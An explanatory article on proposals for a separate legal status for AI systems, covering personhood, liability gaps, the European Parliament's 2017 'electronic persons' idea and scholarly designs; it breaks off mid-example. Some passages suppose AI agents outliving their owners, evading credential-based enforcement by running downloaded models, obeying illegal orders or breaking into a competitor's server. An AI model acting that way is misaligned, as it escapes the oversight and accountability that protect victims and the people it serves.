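# A separate legal status for AI systems

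## Persons, things and the case for a third category

A separate legal status for AI systems would be a set of rights and duties that lawmakers write for AI systems alone. Lawyers call such a status *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind". Legal scholars have discussed the legal position of AI since the 1980s, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". For now AI systems are property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed statutes and court cases and found that the law classed AI systems as objects wherever it had ruled on the question. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. According to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), this reaction shows how few intermediate options legislators have between treating AI as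 a person and treating it as a thing.

The two extremes are persons and things. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. This status is called legal personhood, or "legal personality" in European texts. Human beings are natural persons and get the status by being born. A juridical person is a non-human legal person, such as a company or a state. A thing is whatever the law treats as an object of ownership or control, without rights or duties of its own. If a thing causes damage, a court looks for a person connected with it, such as a dog's owner or a car's manufacturer.

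A person can hold rights without being able to use them. A newborn child, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reserves the term "legal agency" for the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting.

### Personhood as a bundle

The Law Commission (2025), which recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes personhood in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* as a bundle, which commonly includes owning property, making contracts, owing obligations and going to court in one's own name. Different kinds of person hold different bundles. A company can own land and sue a customer, but it cannot vote or marry. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, add that a company has no data protection rights under EU law. A small child, unlike a company, has family ties and strong protection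 against harm, but cannot make contracts without a guardian.

A legal status can also consist of rights without duties. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, gives the example of Ecuador's constitution, under which nature has rights but no duties. Duties without rights are harder to make work, because some duties depend on rights in practice. An AI system with a duty to pay for the harm it caused, for example, could not pay unless it also had the right to own property.

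### Four categories that already exist

The law currently treats AI systems as products by default. Someone owns the system and may sell or delete it, and when it causes harm the victim sues the maker, the seller or the user. This places liability on people and companies that have money and could have prevented the harm. Problems arise where liability depends on what those people could foresee and what care they took. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers would argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the injury. That argument may well fail, since a robot moving around a home might foreseeably hurt a child somehow, even if the risk is tiny. But the makers could still win if they took every reasonable precaution, because the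 English law of negligence makes only careless people pay. The result is a liability gap, in which an AI system causes harm and no existing rule makes anyone pay for it.

Product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, covers some of these cases. However, the Commission doubts that the British statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, applies to AI systems that are only software. It also warns against treating every gap as a defect, because many harms that people cause leave nobody liable either. Alexander and colleagues accept that the strain is real but think stricter liability, compulsory insurance and safety rules can manage it for the kinds of system that existed in 2025.

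Animals, like AI systems, act without instructions and sometimes surprise their owners. The law usually makes the owner pay for the harm an animal causes, often without proof of fault, and lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI. The rule fits AI less well, because a dog owner knows roughly what harm a dog can do and how to prevent it, whereas a general-purpose AI system can cause many unrelated kinds of damage and can also negotiate contracts.

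Several European civil codes also appear to have placed animals in a third category already. Section 90a of the German Civil Code begins "Animals are not things" (translation from Global Animal Law's *Animal Welfare Act* page). It then refers to the special statutes that protect animals, and applies the provisions on things to them, with the necessary modifications, unless another provision says otherwise. Article 641a of the Swiss code likewise provides that animals are not things, then applies the provisions on things to them by default (Lawbrary, *Swiss Civil Code*). *Neither persons nor things* (Bernet Kempers, 2021) describes a growing number of such provisions in private law, which rests on the division between persons and things.

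The German provision dates from 1990 and has modest practical effects. According to teaching slides from the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, the main ones are that compensation for an injured animal may exceed its market price and that there are limits on what creditors may seize. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the airline Iberia, that a pet in transit counts as luggage, so the ordinary cap on compensation for lost luggage applied. A legislature can therefore declare that something is not a thing and still leave it, for most purposes, under the law of things. The special rules for animals mostly serve their welfare or their owners' attachment to them, and it is disputed whether AI systems have any welfare to protect.

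Slavery is the most uncomfortable of the comparisons, but some scholars have developed it in detail because of a Roman device called the *peculium*. A slave in Rome was property and could own nothing. But a master could set aside a fund, the peculium, which the master still legally owned and the slave managed, often by running a business. Suppose the fund held 1,000 coins and the slave bought grain on credit for 1,500. The seller could sue the master, but generally only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had authorised the purchase or profited from it. The master's other wealth was safe, and the seller knew there was something to collect. Ugo Pagallo, one of the scholars who apply the idea to AI, calls the peculium a "proto-limited liability company". In a modern version, the owner of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps and can deal with third parties)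 would deposit a sum, and people who traded with the agent could claim only against that sum.

The law of slavery fits AI systems in that it combined a capable go-between who had no rights with a fund of known size. Chesterman (2026) replies in *From Slaves to Synths?* that legal systems can build such funds today without drawing on the law of slavery, which is not the best argument for them. Alexander and colleagues make a broader objection. Roman and American slaves were persons for some purposes and property for others, which led to repeated contradictions. American lawmakers could not agree whether slaves counted as part of a state's population, and courts had to decide what became of a slave who had lived in a free state. Alexander and colleagues conclude that hybrids of person and thing are unstable. Their history is good evidence about human beings, who always had a claim to full personhood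 that the law denied. It is weaker evidence about a software agent that has no such claim, because much of the pressure that ended the hybrid status came from the wrong done to the people who held it.

The remaining model is the corporation. An AI system with a company's legal rights and duties would hold its own money, sign contracts in its own name and answer for its own debts. This is convenient for commerce, since a trading partner can look up a company and see who is behind it. But the comparison fails because, as Chesterman puts it, a corporation is made up of human beings, whereas an AI system is made by them. Baeyaert (2025) likewise notes in *Beyond Personhood* that courts can hold a company's shareholders, directors and officers to account, and an AI system has no such people.

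The other difficulty is that injured people could go uncompensated. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which owns nothing. Lawmakers could require someone to fund the car, but that would amount to compulsory insurance, and the car's personhood would add little to it. Creating a new company to hold the liability might not help either. AI developers can already create subsidiaries, and Alexander and colleagues see no advance in moving liability into another one. Companies run by AI, the subject of draft laws in 2026, also start as legal persons and have the same problems.

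### What a proposed status has to settle

The existing categories come with answers that courts have worked out over centuries. A new one would start without them, so its drafters would have to decide at least the following:

- Which rights does the system hold? It might own property and sue, or merely have some protection against deletion.
- Which duties does it owe, and by what standard? The Law Commission asks whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable professional, when the system may be better than any professional at some tasks and worse at others.
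- Who acts for it? Directors act for a company and guardians for a child. An AI agent might conclude its own deals, but somebody would still have to receive the court papers.
- Whose money pays? The system could have its own assets, or an insurer or owner could stand behind it. If the owners have limited liability, they lose no more than they put in, whatever the system owes. English companies get that privilege only in return for registering, naming their directors and filing accounts.
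- How does the status end? A court can dissolve a company and divide what is left. Deleting a system with unpaid debts would need a similar procedure.

All of these depend on which systems qualify and what counts as one system. A spam filter probably would not qualify. Even with a sophisticated agent, Alexander and colleagues point out, operators can copy the model to many servers, retrain it or merge it with another, making it unclear which of the resulting systems signed a contract. A company does not have this problem, because its identity is an entry in a register. Drafters could similarly attach the AI status to a registered account or fund, so that the software behind it could change without affecting the status.

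These questions also help distinguish a new status from an old one with a new name. Under what Novelli and colleagues call the singularist view, anything that holds even one right or duty is already a legal person, which leaves no room for a third category. The rival cluster view, which fits actual practice better, takes the adult human as the standard case and treats children and companies as variations on it. Those variations already lack many rights, so having few rights does not make a status new. For example, an AI system that could own property, make contracts and sue, with directors to act for it, would be a company with some powers missing.

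A better test of whether a legal status is new is which law judges apply when the statute does not cover a question. In such cases German judges apply the law of things to animals, because section 90a of the Civil Code requires it, so an animal is still a specially protected kind of thing. If judges applied company law to an AI system in such cases, the system would be a kind of company. A status is new to the extent that it has its own rules, for instance on copies of a system, or on duties that bind a system with no rights. Proposals for partial legal capacity, the ability to hold some listed rights or duties without being a full legal person, may or may not create a new status, depending on which rules they apply to questions the statute does not cover.

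### Two kinds of reason, and Chesterman's answer to both

An instrumental reason for giving AI systems a legal status is that it helps people, for example by giving accident victims someone to sue. An inherent reason is that the system is owed the status because of what it is, perhaps because it can suffer. One kind of reason can apply without the other. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) observes that animals may have moral claims without legal agency, while corporations have legal agency without moral claims. The reason for the status affects which rights and duties it should include. If the purpose is to compensate victims, the system needs assets and victims need a way to sue it, but it need not be conscious, and legislators can repeal the status when it stops being useful. If the system is owed the status, the law would have to start by protecting the system itself, and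 it would be wrong to repeal the status for convenience.

Chesterman has examined both kinds of reason since 2020. He now holds that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He has no doubt about the power to do so. States have given personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and they could also create a new category for AI.

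On the instrumental side, he argues that the liability gaps are often overstated and that creating a new legal person would widen them, since producers and users would have an incentive to shift their risks onto it. Other supposed benefits are already available without legal personhood. Trading algorithms conclude binding agreements on behalf of the firms that use them, and a regulator can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without first convicting a machine. A fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to seek economic gain. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm.

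Chesterman argues against the inherent case for personhood on the grounds that no AI system has given evidence of consciousness, and that sounding human is not such evidence. Courts have refused personhood even to chimpanzees whose intelligence they did not dispute. Forrest (2024), a former US federal judge, starts from the same history of shifting and graded personhood in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, but leans the other way: if we cannot tell whether an AI system is sentient, the "ethical tie" should go to the AI. Chesterman is right that nobody has shown AI systems to be conscious. But his claim that machines "do not suffer" goes further than that, and he also says we do not yet understand consciousness even in ourselves. This uncertainty supports waiting before granting full personhood, but it does not rule out lesser precautions. Chesterman himself allows for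 laws against the wanton destruction of social robots, though mainly for the sake of human sensibilities.

The instrumental half of Chesterman's case depends on there being a person who can be held liable. He concedes that if a system ever operated so independently that no such person existed, legislatures could in principle create a new legal form. An AI agent that has outlived or lost its human principal would be the obvious candidate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to stop such an agent rather than recognise it. Its credential would expire, and every system inside the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead make that agent a person. The cut-off would work only if the agent needs systems that check credentials, so an agent that could earn and spend money outside them is the hardest case for Chesterman's view.

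## The European Parliament's electronic persons and the experts' letter against them

The best-known official proposal for a separate status is one item in a list in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 that also deals with drones, care robots and jobs. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself. It can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, as EU Reporter explained after the vote. The resolution therefore did not create any law or give robots a legal status.

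In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" for the damage that robots cause, and listed six:

- compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, which makers or owners would have to buy, as with cars
- a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers
- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who pay into the fund or jointly insure the robot
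- either a single fund for all smart robots or a fund for each category
- a public register that links each robot to its fund by number
- "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause"

Under paragraph 56, responsibility for the time being "must lie with a human and not a robot". The Parliament's definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so an AI agent that exists only as software would apparently not have qualified.

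Sources give two different counts for the vote. The press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued on the afternoon of the vote gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, as do Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* and Insurance Journal (2017). The *Civil law rules on robotics* page in the Parliament's legislative database gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is very probably from the final vote. The second may be from one of the separate votes on several recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of the text) and amendments. Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's votes, lists these individually.

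### A draft that went further

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Parliament, wrote the first version in May 2016. Her *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations" without deferring them to the long run. By 12 January 2017 the legal affairs committee had adopted the longer-term wording, according to Gènéthique's *European Parliament*. The committee approved the whole report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The final text no longer mentions rights for electronic persons.

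A less noticed change, to the rule on responsibility, matters more for the argument. Under Delvaux's draft, the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the lower other parties' responsibility would be. That rule would itself have created a liability gap, because someone else would have had to take on the rest of the liability, and the robot was the obvious candidate. The final paragraph 56 reverses the rule, so that the greater the robot's autonomy and the longer its training, the greater the responsibility of whoever trained it. This removed much of the reason for electronic persons, but the Parliament kept them on the list.

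The compensation fund changed too. In the draft, it could take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, which would have made it something like the robot's own bank account. The final text kept the words that the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation but dropped the half of the sentence describing what else it should do.

### Does autonomy leave nobody to pay?

The Parliament set out its reasons in recitals AB to AI. As an argument they come to roughly this:

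1. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its maker, operator, owner or user.
2. When a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules will not identify who has to pay for the damage. EU product liability law does not fill the gap, because robots learn from experience and behave in ways nobody foresaw.
3. A new legal category, "with its own specific features and implications", might therefore be needed.

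The claim about tools is true in a sense, but a robot that is no longer a simple tool can still be somebody's responsibility. The Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a participant in a Utrecht University seminar on the resolution, objects that the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, could be described as taking decisions too. No robot is free of external influence either, since somebody has to build it. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at Harvard, told Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions, but nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

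The argument depends mostly on the claim in recital AF that the traditional rules will fail to identify who pays. The Parliament had already weakened that claim in recital AD, where it accepted that existing rules cover cases in which a particular person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. It added that makers, operators, owners or users "could be held strictly liable", meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

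Suppose a delivery robot learns by itself that a playground is a good shortcut, and knocks over a child. If liability depends on fault, the child's parents must show that someone should have foreseen the shortcut, and they may lose. If the operator is strictly liable, the court only needs to know whose robot it was and that it caused the injury. The register in paragraph 59 could help establish whose robot it was. The gap described in recital AF is therefore in fault-based law, and lawmakers can close it by changing the rule that applies to people.

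A defender of the resolution could answer that "could be" is weaker than "are". In 2017 no general EU rule made robot operators strictly liable, and national laws differed. That was a good reason for the Parliament to ask for legislation, as it did, but a weaker reason to create a new kind of legal person.

Recital AH also understates what product liability law covered at the time. The Parliament wrote that the 1985 directive could cover only a robot's manufacturing defects. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study for the Parliament's own legal affairs committee, had already pointed out that the directive could also apply if a maker gave too little warning of a robot's dangers or fitted deficient safety systems. Some damage from a robot's ability to learn might also count as the result of a defect. But the study accepted that the cause of an accident could be harder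 to establish when a robot learns by itself, and under the directive the victim had to prove both the defect and the causal link. This problem of evidence was the strongest part of the Parliament's case, but a victim who sued an electronic person would still have to prove what the robot had done.

Recital AG similarly claims that machines which choose their counterparties and negotiate terms make the traditional rules of contract "inapplicable". This is too strong, because trading algorithms were already making contracts that bound the firms using them.

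Even if there were a gap, an electronic person could fill it only with money that people gave it or let it keep. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reports supporters' suggestion that a compulsory insurance scheme could draw on the wealth a robot builds up over its "existence". That wealth would otherwise have gone to the owner, so the owner would be contributing indirectly.

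### The study and the open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, wrote the study in response to Delvaux's draft and finished it in October 2016. In it she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Her main argument was that if there is a human being behind the electronic person, as there is behind a company, the new person is an elaborate fiction with no purpose, because the law could deal with the human directly. Without a human behind it, the law would have to treat a machine with no consciousness or will of its own as an actor in legal life, which Nevejans thought impossible then and probably for a long time to come.

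The second half of the dilemma is more persuasive than the first. Companies also have humans behind them, but they are still useful because they limit liability. An electronic person with a human representative could be useful in the same way, though possibly at the expense of victims.

Nevejans also argued that the status would unavoidably bring rights, and asked whether an agricultural robot could then demand leave. The question was fair, because the draft provided for "specific rights" without listing them. But it does not show that such rights are unavoidable, since a statute can give an entity the power to own property and nothing else.

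The Parliament kept the idea despite the study, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter "to fight against this drift", as she put it in a call for signatures published by the organisers of the French technology event SIDO (2018). The letter is dated 5 April 2018, and 156 people had signed by then or soon after, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). They came from 14 countries and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads. RENFORCE Blog counted 257 signatories by 8 June.

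In the letter, printed in full in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories ask for EU rules that protect users and third parties and also help the industry. But they object to paragraph 59(f), first on technical grounds. They argue that the Parliament relied on a false claim that liability for the damage would be impossible to prove. They say this claim rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" and on a picture of robots taken from science fiction.

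This was a fair description of robots in 2018, but it was a weak answer to a proposal about the long run, and it has become weaker as AI systems have improved. The point about proof has held up better, because a robot normally still has a maker and an owner whom a victim can sue, however capable it becomes.

The legal part of the letter considers three models for the status. If lawmakers copied the status of a natural person, robots would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and this would conflict with the human rights of people. If they copied the status of a company, there would have to be human beings behind the robot "to represent and direct it", and the signatories say that a robot has none. The third model is the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories call it extremely complex and say it would still need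 a human trustee and would not settle who is liable.

James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the human rights argument was circular because it claims that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant that robots' rights might conflict with people's, all rights can conflict with other rights. He is right that conflict alone proves little. But it is harder to justify limiting a person's rights for a machine that has no interests, and Hughes agreed that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing. The larger weakness in the letter's argument is that the Parliament had not proposed human rights for robots. Delvaux had compared the status to that of corporations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry*.

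The most quoted objection, that manufacturers could escape liability, comes from interviews, not from the letter. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who also signed the letter, called it "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delcker reports that some manufacturers supported the status, but the robot makers' association in Germany had opposed it. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the engineering federation VDMA said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the idea would be bureaucratic and hold the industry back (Fortune, 2016).

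Makers could have used the status to shift risk if the law had let the robot's debts replace theirs, but paragraph 59(f) did not require that. The explicit offer of protection was in paragraph 59(c), on limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and it would have worked without any electronic person. Delvaux's draft confined the limit to property damage. In paragraph 52 of the final resolution, the Parliament likewise asked that victims of other kinds of damage not recover less because a machine had caused it. A pedestrian with a broken leg would therefore have kept a full claim, but the owner of a dented car might have gone uncompensated if the fund was empty.

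### A status that copies none of the three

The signatories concluded that legal personality for robots is inappropriate whatever the model, but they argued against only three models. The Parliament had asked about a "specific" status and, in recital AC, about a new category. A *sui generis* status would not need to include a right to dignity, a board of directors or a trustee. Even supporters of the letter read it narrowly. RENFORCE Blog, whose author signed the letter, interprets it as rejecting personality "at least insofar as" lawmakers rely on existing models, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that also signed, summarises it similarly.

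Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who did not sign the letter, told Gizmodo that robots would probably need "a different form of personhood", with different rights and responsibilities, partly because they can be copied. He thought the machines of 2018 were almost certainly too simple to qualify for it. Legal scholars have since developed versions of this idea, including partial legal capacity.

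So the letter does not rule out a status of its own kind, but the objection to the company model applies to any status that lets a machine owe money. If a person or a company has to answer claims for the machine, Nevejans can again ask why the law does not make that person or company liable directly, and designers of such a status would find this difficult to answer.

Delvaux replied on 13 April 2018 that the Parliament had asked only for a study of the consequences and that the experts had read only part of the report, according to Hansens in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She preferred another of the resolution's options, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. The Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti defended the status itself to Delcker. She thought that holding makers or owners liable would stop working once robots were fully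 autonomous, and she wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have", which would not mean that they were conscious or could marry.

Delvaux is right about the text. But when a legislature asks for a study of an idea, it also makes the idea more respectable, and she told Delcker that her main aim had been to start a public debate. It was also doubtful whether the EU had the competence to create the status, which Sybe de Vries questioned at the Utrecht seminar. The likely legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise laws for the internal market, and that power would have been hard to use to justify an entirely new civil law regime for robots.

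### EU liability law since the letter

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. It appointed an expert group on liability and new technologies, which reported in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm they cause. The group noted that an electronic person would need assets for claims against it to be worth anything. Those assets would in effect cap liability, and victims would try to pursue the people behind it, as creditors do with companies. The group recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public spaces, and a lighter burden of proof for victims where the technology makes a claim too difficult to prove.

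The Parliament then dropped the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020, saying that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary because nearly all the harm they do results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. Recital AD had already implied a similar alternative.

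The Commission did not adopt that scheme either. In September 2022 it proposed two directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing on the basis of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

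The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which replaces the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to robots already on the market by then.

The new directive answers much of what the Parliament complained about in recitals AH and AI:

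| Complaint in 2017 | Rule in the 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Robots learn and behave unpredictably after sale | Courts take a product's ability to keep learning into account, and a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm |
| Victims cannot prove the defect or its cause | Courts can order disclosure and may presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right |
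| Victims cannot identify who must pay | If the maker is outside the EU, victims can turn to an importer or authorised representative, and in some cases to a warehousing and delivery firm or an online platform |

It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a victim can now claim for harm caused by an AI system that has no physical body. If the delivery robot from the earlier example went on sale in 2027, the child's parents could sue its maker without proving carelessness. They would still have to show that the robot was defective, but a robot that taught itself to drive through playgrounds would probably meet that test.

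Some of the gap remains. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A small business whose AI agent orders €50,000 of the wrong stock therefore has to rely on contract law or national rules on fault. The withdrawn directive might sometimes have helped in such cases. Makers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. In 2020 the Parliament wanted operators to be strictly liable even when the product had no defect, but the directive does not require this.

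Lawmakers could deal with each of these by extending the liability of makers and operators. That would not help the victims of an agent whose operator has disappeared and whose maker is bankrupt or unknown, but a compulsory fund could pay them without making the agent a legal person.

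## Scholarly proposals for a limited status

Several legal scholars have proposed legal statuses for AI systems that are more limited than the European Parliament's electronic person. One would let a system make contracts for its owner and do little else. Others would give the system a single right, or only duties. A limited status is easier to defend against the fear of robot rights, but what it adds to existing law is less clear.

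### Powers granted one at a time

The best known of these designs is partial legal capacity, which German lawyers call *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) traces the idea to the 1930s, when it described a human being or association that had legal capacity only under specific rules. The Nazi state used a distorted version to deprive Jews of their rights. The idea survived in court judgments about unborn children and companies awaiting registration. A child conceived before its father's death can inherit from him if it is born alive. A company that has been set up but not yet registered follows its articles and the parts of company law that do not depend on registration.

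The German legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer wants to extend partial legal capacity to AI systems. He describes them as "sophisticated servants" and would treat them as legal subjects only as far as that role requires. An agent that buys parts, for example, needs the power to make contracts for its owner, but not wages or free speech. Lawmakers would have to justify each right they added, rather than each right they withheld, as they would under full personhood. Schirmer thinks this would avoid disputes about workers' rights and constitutional rights.

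Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, proposes a limited status that would not require a court to find that the software has a mind. Drawing on contract law, he argues that a software agent can make a legally effective declaration itself, so that its offers are more than an extension of its programmer's intentions. The agent would negotiate the contract, but the owner would be the party to it and have the duty to pay. Teubner would also make the owner liable for the agent's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's.

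The system's function has to limit its powers, which is difficult to achieve. Mocanu observes that companies usually word their stated purposes so broadly that nobody can challenge a deal for going beyond them. A general-purpose AI agent could have the same problem, since an agent that can do almost any office task could need almost any power. Mocanu suggests registers that list each system's functions and the capacities they require. Someone would have to update the entry whenever an owner gave the agent a new task.

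Mocanu's own proposal, a gradient of personhood, is more abstract. It starts from the Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki's version of the bundle view, in which no single element is necessary or sufficient for personhood. Mocanu objects that this view draws an arbitrary line between persons and non-persons, because removing one element never seems to turn a person into a non-person. On a gradient, personhood depends on which elements an entity has as well as how many, just as different amounts of red, green and blue produce different colours. An AI system could then be a person for some purposes and not for others.

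Mocanu presents this as a sketch, without a list of rights and duties or a rule about who pays. A gradient also still needs sharp lines, because a judge must decide whether a particular system may sue. Lawmakers could draw those lines by listing the system's powers, but partial legal capacity already works that way. The gradient is therefore more useful as an explanation of how partial capacity is possible than as a status of its own.

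### One right, or only duties

Tomasz Pietrzykowski, a Polish legal philosopher, developed the category of "non-personal subjects of law" with animals in mind. As Mocanu describes it, an animal in this category would have one right, to have its interests weighed whenever a legal decision affects it. The animal provisions in the German and Swiss civil codes provide less than this. If lawmakers extended the category to AI, a court deciding whether a company may delete a system would have to weigh the system's interests, though it could still allow the deletion. Someone would have to represent the system, and its owner would remain liable for any harm. The right would protect nothing if the system had no interests, so this design only makes sense for people who think that AI systems have them, or might.

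In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which would be "legal actors" without being legal persons. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that serve their principals even when the orders are illegal. Developers would have to build agents that refuse unlawful instructions. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), regulators would authorise designs in advance, and violations would lead to sanctions.

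An agent that owns nothing can still meet a duty to refuse, for example by declining to break into a competitor's server, but it could not meet a duty to pay. If it did break in, the people who built or used it would have to pay, so the design does more to prevent harm than to compensate for it.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the conventional sense, so developers cannot make illegal behaviour impossible by writing rules into them. This is a good objection to any promise of perfect obedience. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to test their systems against a legal standard, because the standard can be useful even if some systems fail it.

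The reason for placing the duty on the agent is less clear, since lawmakers could get the same tests by requiring developers to build law-abiding agents. It might help with vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit. The rule normally requires that the employee has done something wrong, and a thing cannot do wrong in law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hands a start-up to a team of AI agents without any oversight, and notes that it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they do. If the agents had legal duties, a court could find that they had broken them and make the founder pay, though a statute that made the founder strictly liable would be simpler.

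### Agents with their own money

The most ambitious design comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They treat personhood as a set of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for whatever problem it has. For an autonomous agent that pursues a goal, they suggest a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", with three rights and four duties:

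- rights to perpetuity, property and contract
- duties of mandate adherence, transparency, systemic non-harm and self-maintenance

The agent could keep running, own property and make binding agreements, as long as it stuck to its assigned purpose, operated openly, did not endanger the systems around it and kept itself going. A "Flexible" version would have no duty to stick to a mandate. A "Temporary" version would lose the right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under specified conditions. These suggestions are brief, and a statute would need to define terms such as "systemic non-harm" much more precisely.

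The design is meant mainly for agents that outlive their owners, pay for their own servers and then cause harm. Leibo and colleagues considered requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but they expect sponsors to die, disappear or hide behind shell companies. They prefer maritime law's approach, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's capital or order the "arrest" of its software.

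Alexander and colleagues read the same body of law differently. In their view, an action against a ship or a cargo gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but does not make the object responsible for anything. If they are right, a court could seize a dead owner's AI agent and its bank balance without making the agent a person. Personhood would be more useful to people who want to keep trading with the agent, because they need a party that can owe them something.

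Enforcement is the other problem. Leibo and colleagues would require agents to register and have model providers refuse service to agents that break the rules. Neither this nor a scheme of expiring credentials would stop an agent that can operate without those providers, for example by running a downloaded model on a rented server.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, published in May 2026, also starts by arguing that AI systems do not fit the division between subjects and objects of law. It proposes "limited legal personhood", but the legal person would be an ordinary limited company, for example in Cyprus. An AI system would run the company's daily business. A holding company controlled by a human would own the company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. The paper contrasts this with the Parliament's attempt to create a new category.

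The holding company is supposed to bear ultimate liability, but a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. The paper relies partly on courts to "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, which courts do sparingly. A written guarantee from the holding company would protect creditors better. The author, Karsten Brensing, is setting up a pilot through his AGI Rights Project.

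The table compares the designs. Where a proposal leaves payment to existing law, the last column says so.

| Design | Rights | Duties | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial legal capacity | Powers its function requires | Only those that go with its powers | The system, for its owner | The owner |
| Gradient of personhood | Vary by purpose | Vary by purpose | Left open | Left open |
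| Non-personal subject | To have its interests weighed | None | Someone who speaks for it | The owner, under existing law |
| Duties without rights | None | To obey the law and refuse illegal orders | The system, for its principal | People behind it, under existing law |
| Chartered Autonomous Entity | Perpetuity, property, contract | Mandate, transparency, non-harm, self-maintenance | The system itself | The system, from its own assets |
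| AI-run company with a human-controlled parent | Those of a company | Those of a company, plus a binding purpose | The system, under the parent's veto | The company, then supposedly the parent |

### An order for 60,000 euros

Suppose a workshop owner authorises an AI agent to spend up to €10,000 on parts. The agent agrees to pay €60,000, and the seller, who does not know about the limit, delivers the parts.

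If the agent is a mere tool, the law treats the order as the owner's own. The owner owes €60,000, unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. In 2020, for example, Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked mainly at what the programmer on the winning side had known, and he had not known of any mistake.

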